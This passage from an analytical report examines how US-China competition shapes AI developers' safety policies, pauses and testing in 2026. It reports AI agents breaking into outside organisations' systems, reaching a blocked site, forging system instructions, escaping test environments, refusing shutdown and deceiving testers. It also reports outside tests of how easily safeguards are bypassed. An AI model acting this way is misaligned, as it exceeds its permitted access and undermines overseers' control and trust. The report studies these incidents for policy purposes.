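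| The follower's enmity | Official statements | How Chinese decision-makers would compare an American victory with a disaster |
| The safety tax | Research cited by Jensen and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless models improved similarly with size | The same safety tests on models of many sizes, with the compute spent on safety recorded |
| How quickly rivals notice a change of speed | Public releases | Regular reports on internal models |

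The safety tax is probably the easiest to measure, because a developer could train several models, varying how much compute it uses for safety. Enmity is the hardest, since leaders have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. Their choices would be better evidence than their speeches. For example, if a Chinese developer was behind and still delayed a model over safety, that would suggest it feared an accident more than an American victory.

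Researchers could also test the basic prediction without knowing the level of enmity. They would need to know how many weeks each American developer tested each major model, and how far the developer led its closest rival at the time. If tests did not get longer as leads grew, even among models with similar risks, that would be strong evidence against the idea that a lead makes developers more careful.

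## What American developers have done under competition

Developers don't publish how long they test each model, so the public evidence consists of their safety policies and several occasions in 2026 when American developers slowed down. In some of the policies, the company states how a rival's behaviour would change its own.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety policies listed capability levels and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards. Anthropic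 acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment because of competition it expected.

Three commitments about competitors partly replaced the old one. They are still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026:

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
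| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors at that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Supporters of chip denial hope that a developer with a lead will use it to work on safety. The first promise comes close to that, but it applies only to very advanced models. In February, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July, the company added that a model would not meet the test if it only offset a slowdown that had other causes.

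None of the commitments mentions a country, so OpenAI counts as a competitor just as DeepSeek does. A longer lead over China would not oblige Anthropic to wait if OpenAI or Google were close behind. Chip controls could matter more to the second promise, because a single careless developer at the frontier releases Anthropic from it. Keeping Chinese developers away from the frontier might therefore help, but only if the American developers there were all careful.

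Since April the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that earlier versions let the company drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that Anthropic had let people believe it was bound. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the revision abandons a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. The old promise was certainly weaker than it sounded, but Anthropic had to rewrite its policy publicly before breaking it, whereas the new policy lets the company go ahead without a rewrite.

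OpenAI has had a clause about rivals since April 2025. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, allows it to adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first do four things:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm;
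- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This clause doesn't name a country either, so a release by Meta could trigger it as easily as one by Moonshot.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared. The duty to announce any adjustment is a safeguard, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. In mid-2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 Axios reported that the company intended to rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may change.

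### The pauses of 2026

The companies acted more cautiously in the second half of 2026 than these clauses suggest. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its first pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and monitor more of them, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

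In late September it went further and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them to operate tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites, and the Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round internet restrictions during training. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

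In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted hacking tests with outside partners. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise, for several weeks.

Anthropic's largest delay came later, on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Anthropic was training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the lost time.

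Outsiders can't easily confirm such a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

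### Lead, incidents or outside pressure?

OpenAI's pauses look like responses to incidents. The first followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the second came within days of the incident reported in September. A comfortable lead probably doesn't explain them, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have had one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If so, OpenAI slowed down while a close rival was ahead of it, which suggests that a frightening accident can make a company careful even when it isn't leading.

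Political and legal pressure probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios, so it could have influenced only the later pause. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was already investigating the large AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. OpenAI would also have expected lawsuits and hostile hearings after another accident, whether or not anyone in Washington told it to stop.

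Outside pressure had a clearer effect on disclosure. According to KTVU, Google revealed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

The best evidence that a company gave up some of its lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June, and that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Supporters of a longer lead predict this behaviour. But this is the company's own account, given months later. Mythos was also unusually good at hacking, so a developer with no lead might also have hesitated to release it, since criminals could use it against the developer's own customers.

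The November delay is harder to interpret. Amodei said no incident had caused it, and Anthropic was in a strong position. Eleven days earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record. A comfortable lead may well have made the delay easier. The delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. The shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. But a broker recommended them and they joined a major stock index that same day, which would have raised the price anyway.

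Slowing down can also save money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that it suits the developers because each new generation of models costs far more to train, and investors can more easily see a path to profit if spending grows more slowly. This financial benefit makes the delay a weaker test of what Anthropic would sacrifice, though it doesn't make the delay insincere.

Six weeks is also short compared with the American lead over China. It is about 1.4 months, and public tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind, so the delay would use up

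1.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 17% to 1.4 ÷ 4 ≈ 35%

of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Anthropic could afford that without any new chip controls. It could much more easily lose six weeks' advantage over OpenAI or Google.

### Calls for a slower pace

Employees called for a slower pace in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", before their bosses did. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, later resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

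On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers had to improve capabilities more slowly. He had two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

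1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

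Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. By December thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the access they had promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

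Amodei's condition for the slowdown was that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wanted limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation.

This is a more relaxed position than the one he took in 2025. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that he then hoped export controls would give the United States a two-year lead, and that it could use part of that time to work on safeguards. He feared that if the two countries drew level, neither would be able to slow down. In 2026 the US lead in public models was only a few months, but he called for a slowdown anyway. Either he had come to see the danger as greater, or a country needs less of a lead to be careful than he used to think.

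In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the November delay, Amodei asked Congress to make precautions compulsory. He proposed risk assessments, independent testing that could block dangerous models, and evaluators inside every frontier developer. He also wanted legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the strongest models may advance. The second limit could be a cap on the compute companies use to improve capabilities, but he prefers a ban on training or releasing models above a given level without adequate safeguards. He still called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also supported the three chip bills before Congress.

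One of his proposals would make the lead over China matter more. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. For two generations of models, the longer wait adds up to

2 × 90 = 180 days, or about six months

which is as long as the whole measured lead. The real delay would be shorter, since engineers could keep working with older models, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would slow down a little too. Still, a rule of this kind could use up in two or three rounds what a single company's six-week delay barely touches. Chip controls would give Congress more room for such a rule, if it wanted one.

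A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit would rise as developers proved they could control each level. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently, so their results are hard to compare. According to UA.News, the proposal did not cover the role of governments or the consequences for a company that broke the rules.

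Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that a general slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that all of them will. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. Nvidia earns its money from data centres, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

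On 29 September Trump, who had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", signed a White House accord with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could make developers' safety claims more believable, but the reported terms don't give developers more time for safety work.

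Critics suspect that the companies want rules that would hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get such rules. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. Semafor reported that one of the company's lobbyists then promised changes, including on whether federal law would override state law. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to set the threshold. If they set it low, start-ups and open-weight developers would have to comply as well.

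### What the companies spend on safety

No leading American developer is known to publish its yearly spending on safety, or the share of its staff or compute that it assigns to safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a number.

Anthropic's staff moves in November come closest to a figure for safety spending, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many people had been working on capabilities. Moving 150 people would be 15% of a capabilities staff of 1,000, but 5% of a staff of 3,000. Some of the new work, such as fixing vulnerabilities, also protects the company's trade secrets and would make commercial sense without any concern for safety.

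OpenAI did not say how much its pauses cost either. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but chips that stop training one model can serve customers or run other experiments, so the company probably lost much less than two weeks' worth of compute. Anthropic is now a listed company and has to file regular accounts, which will show its research spending but need not report safety spending separately.

### How much of the pressure comes from China?

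Most of the pressure developers describe comes from competitors in general. Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment because "multiple AI developers" determine the overall risk, and it warned in its prospectus that it could lose ground to competitors. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". Karpf agrees on that point, and describes a handful of American companies fighting for market share and investors' money.

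China has more influence on what the companies and the government refuse to do. Amodei cites authoritarian states when he rejects a complete stop to AI development, and Trump cites the American lead when he rejects slowing it down. If fear of China keeps the federal government from setting common rules, American developers have to keep racing one another, because agreeing among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

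Chip controls can't ease that domestic race by themselves. They could help by making politicians confident enough to accept a rule for all American developers, but Trump has so far drawn the opposite conclusion from the American lead.

A few disclosures would show which rivals affect a developer's decisions. Each company could tell its evaluators in advance when it plans to train, test and release a model. The evaluators could later publish how long each stage took and why any dates changed. If tests regularly got shorter after an American competitor's release but not after a Chinese one, domestic rivalry would be the better explanation. The companies would also have to report what their unreleased models can do, since a developer may be reacting to a lead that the public can't see.

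Anthropic plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it has followed its policy's procedures. The reviewer could also record whether the company thought it had a "significant lead", and over whom.

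## What Chinese developers and regulators do about safety

American developers write their own safety policies and can change them, whereas in China the government sets most of the requirements. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard from developers and people close to the regulators at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, they conclude that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. A Chinese developer's spending on safety therefore depends heavily on what the rules cover.

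### Binding rules on content

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes how these requirements grew into a formal registry. The assessment largely tests what the model writes. Under the national standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers have to be acceptable. Graylin's contacts told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that the misuse of AI to make weapons gets comparatively little attention.

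Developers must also label AI-generated content and report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The law doesn't require companies to tell the public, as Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public first heard about it from the victim. A Chinese victim would also report to the authorities, so outsiders might never hear of a similar break-in. Zhipu AI kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, but later took it down and said future findings would appear in state databases.

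Regulators usually write a narrow rule for each new use of AI, an approach that The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls "small-incision". In 2026 they added rules on AI agents and companion chatbots. The guidelines on agents, which three agencies issued in May, name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They tell developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A mandatory national standard for agent safety is also being prepared. Brian Tse, head of the safety research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

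None of China's binding rules imposes extra duties once a model reaches a certain level of capability, according to findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a recent revision of the cybersecurity law didn't add any binding duties for AI developers either.

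This partly reflects a deliberate policy. In the DigiChina forum, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang says the Five-Year Plan calls for "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks appear. That works when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because the harm is limited and the company can fix the model. But it works much less well when an open-weight model helps people make weapons, since nobody can recall the model after the first misuse.

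### Guidance on catastrophes

The government addresses the larger dangers through non-binding guidance. Every September since 2024, the standards committee TC260 has published a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's supervision. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without issuing more binding rules.

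The 2024 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that a future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. It also sorted risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The Carnegie Endowment notes that version 2.0 is not binding but could show what later standards and regulations will contain.

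The current version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, *3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). In it, the committee warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers and hide what they can do. It mentions reports of models that refused to shut down, and of others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also wants officials to watch for AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. But it calls innovation and development the "first priority".

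Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a large state-affiliated think tank gave this risk a medium-to-low priority around the end of 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. On 30 September 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under the Beijing city government, wrote in a newspaper for Communist Party officials that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence before scientists have confirmed that people can control it.

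In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to have testers try to make their models misbehave. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes a researcher, Singer, who sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries, but warns that the Party's political goals restrict what Chinese companies and scientists can do.

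The strictest Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Each has a "yellow line", at which the developer should strengthen safeguards, and a "red line", at which it should suspend development or deployment. The red line resembles the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, but no company has to follow the framework.

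| Rule or commitment | Binding? | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Yes | Content and data |
| Labelling and incident reporting | Yes | Content; serious incidents, reported to the authorities |
| Guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Guidelines; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Improper behaviour by agents, including loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | All kinds of risk, including catastrophes and loss of control |
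| Industry commitments (December 2024) | No | Testing and other safety practices |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | No | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that no leading Chinese company had published its own safety policy and argues that Beijing already has the legal tools to require one.

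### What developers disclose

SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only specific results for a named model, such as how well the model resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. It found such results for 31 models, or 3.6%. The companies had published results by the day of release for only nine of those 31.

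The percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. Chinese developers release many small variants of the same model, and a company could have tested one privately. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable count for American developers. It did find that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. That finding is more telling than the percentage because it concerns only the strongest models.

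The companies are more open about what goes wrong in training. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026. DeepSeek reported that one of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub despite being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly secured test environment or into another organisation's computers. Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming of these companies. This is a marked change from the release of its V3.2 model, for which the LessWrong post reports finding no documented safety testing.

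### How the models do in tests

Most outside tests find that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from a 2025 CAISI evaluation of how easily an attacker could divert an agent from its user's task. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so its findings are politically convenient. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no such controls to defend, also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. Colville's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that the institute's testers could often get help with hacking by simply asking again.

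Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, scores models on how much harm they could do and how well their safeguards work. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers an early edition of these scores, reports that the highest risk score rose 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control within a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk throughout. The cyberattack risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell.

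The later editions are less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold. Concordia AI works on safety, so it gains attention when risks rise, but it also publishes unflattering results about companies in its own country, which makes its findings more believable.

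Other Chinese evaluators have clearer conflicts of interest. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models, but it also helped write the framework with the red lines, tested models against it, and found that none had crossed one. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a competitor's model before release. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs voluntary safety assessments that end in a certificate (Ding, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Its published results mostly concern hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up (Ding, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). The China AI Safety and Development Association calls itself a counterpart to the British and American institutes, but in June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that it did not appear equipped to test frontier models.

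In September 2026 Alibaba compared its newest Qwen model with models from Zhipu, OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers, though Qwen tried too. Alibaba competes with Zhipu, so an independent tester should repeat the comparison.

Grades for whole companies agree with the tests, with one exception. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, ranked no Chinese company in the top three of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). But the index's reviewers thought China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some points.

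Even good safeguards may not last on an open-weight model, since users can weaken or remove them, as TC260 acknowledges.

### Do scarce chips leave less for testing?

Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners, and that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more compute. This is the only direct testimony that the chip controls reduce testing in China, and it comes from people who want the controls lifted. Graylin and colleagues don't name any test that a company dropped.

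A rough calculation suggests that ordinary tests are too cheap for a chip shortage to prevent them. Suppose Alibaba had tested Qwen3-235B on a million questions, with answers of 10,000 tokens each. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter per token, so the tests would need

2 × 22 billion × 10 billion = 4.4 × 10^20 calculations

Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.8 × 10^24 operations, so the tests take less than 0.01% as many. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but even if that made the tests take 50 times as much chip time, they would use less than half a percent of the chip time needed for training.

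Other safety work needs far more compute. If a test finds a serious fault, the developer may have to retrain part of the model. Research into why models deceive people can involve many separate training runs. A company may also want a second model to monitor users' conversations for misuse. If the second model is a tenth the size of the first and processes every conversation, it adds roughly a tenth to the computing work. Moonshot could hardly have spared that much when it stopped taking new subscribers. The shortage could therefore plausibly explain why developers do less research, retraining and monitoring, but it is a poor excuse for publishing no test results.

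### Engineers and state money

Moving to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time. Graylin's contacts counted the time they spend adapting models to domestic hardware among the effects of the chip shortage. That is good evidence of a burden on the companies, but not that they do less safety work as a result. An engineer who rewrites code for Huawei's processors might otherwise have made the model faster, and many would not have the skills to test it for knowledge of biological weapons.

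Zhipu is an awkward case for this argument. It trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, according to Triolo, so it has probably spent more effort on moving to them than most of its competitors. It still released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages, as Concordia AI reported in September 2026. But Alibaba's test ranked GLM-5.3 last at staying inside the test environment.

State money could push companies to spend more or less on safety. Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese banks are expanding their loans to technology companies, some by about 30%, while the Five-Year Plan adds government purchases of computing services and ways to share investors' risks. Any of this support could be made conditional on a safety test, but neither Triolo nor Graylin mentions such a condition.

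Officials who hand out support seem to have incentives that favour speed. Graylin reports that local leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Only social stability gives them a reason to worry about what a model might do, and a scandal over forbidden content threatens it sooner than a model's hidden ability to deceive testers.

DeepSeek could show what state money does to a frontier developer. It is now partly state-owned, and Graylin says its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will support it. A company that doesn't have to please customers every month could more easily delay a model. But a government that wants a national champion might press the company to keep up with OpenAI. Both outcomes are still conjecture.

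The planned national computing network could also be used to reserve compute for independent testers, or to deny it to developers who skip safety tests, but none of the official plans is known to provide for either. The network will also need protection. TC260 warns that flaws in chips, scheduling platforms or the links between regions could let attackers steal a model or hijack its training, and that such problems could spread through a linked system.

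TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. By that definition, replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's counts as a safety measure. If Beijing ever publishes a figure for spending on AI safety, it might include spending on chips.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with chips

American companies with plenty of chips don't all have good safety records. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a podcast host's visit, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead over China in safety. If so, a shortage of chips can't be the main reason for weak safeguards.

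Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, who studies how easily people can get round safeguards, found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. Some gap between American and Chinese models therefore remains even without OpenAI and Anthropic.

Regulation could explain part of it. A Chinese company can't legally offer its chatbot to the public if it fails the content test, but no binding rule requires it to test whether the chatbot could help someone make biological weapons. It would make sense for companies to put their effort into the content test.

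The companies' age may also matter. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023 and have had less time than OpenAI to build safety teams. But age can't be the whole explanation, because SemiAnalysis also included Alibaba and Tencent in its count, and both are decades old.

Distance from the frontier fits recent events best as an explanation. A developer has little reason to test a model for abilities that no model of its generation has. In the autumn of 2026, as Chinese models became much better at hacking, ByteDance set up a new safety department and Moonshot restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. They did this even though chips were still scarce. But they may have been reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face in July or to a CAC official's warning about such break-ins on 1 September.

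### Telling the explanations apart

The November 2026 US rule on rented compute is a natural experiment, because it probably hurts some Chinese developers more than others. Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, according to Triolo. The rule may also delay Zhipu's next model, but Zhipu has trained on Chinese chips. Both companies answer to the same regulators, so a change in Chinese rules should affect them similarly.

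Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot cuts its testing from ten weeks per model to six after losing its rented chips, while Zhipu goes from eight weeks to seven. The extra loss at Moonshot would be

(10 − 6) − (8 − 7) = 3 weeks

and scarcity would be the likeliest cause, provided that nothing else had changed at only one of the companies. If both instead added tests when the mandatory standard for agents took effect, regulation would matter more.

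Researchers could check whether distance from the frontier matters by comparing each Chinese model with the American model it matches in capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests, so a fair comparison would consider which tests OpenAI published for GPT-5 rather than for its newest model. Including a young European developer that can buy Nvidia's chips, such as France's Mistral, would help separate the effect of a company's age from that of its access to chips.

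SemiAnalysis could start by repeating its count for American and European developers. Testing times are harder to get because Chinese companies, like American ones, rarely publish them. The CAC could ask for them when a company registers a new service. It already receives the incident reports that the public doesn't see.
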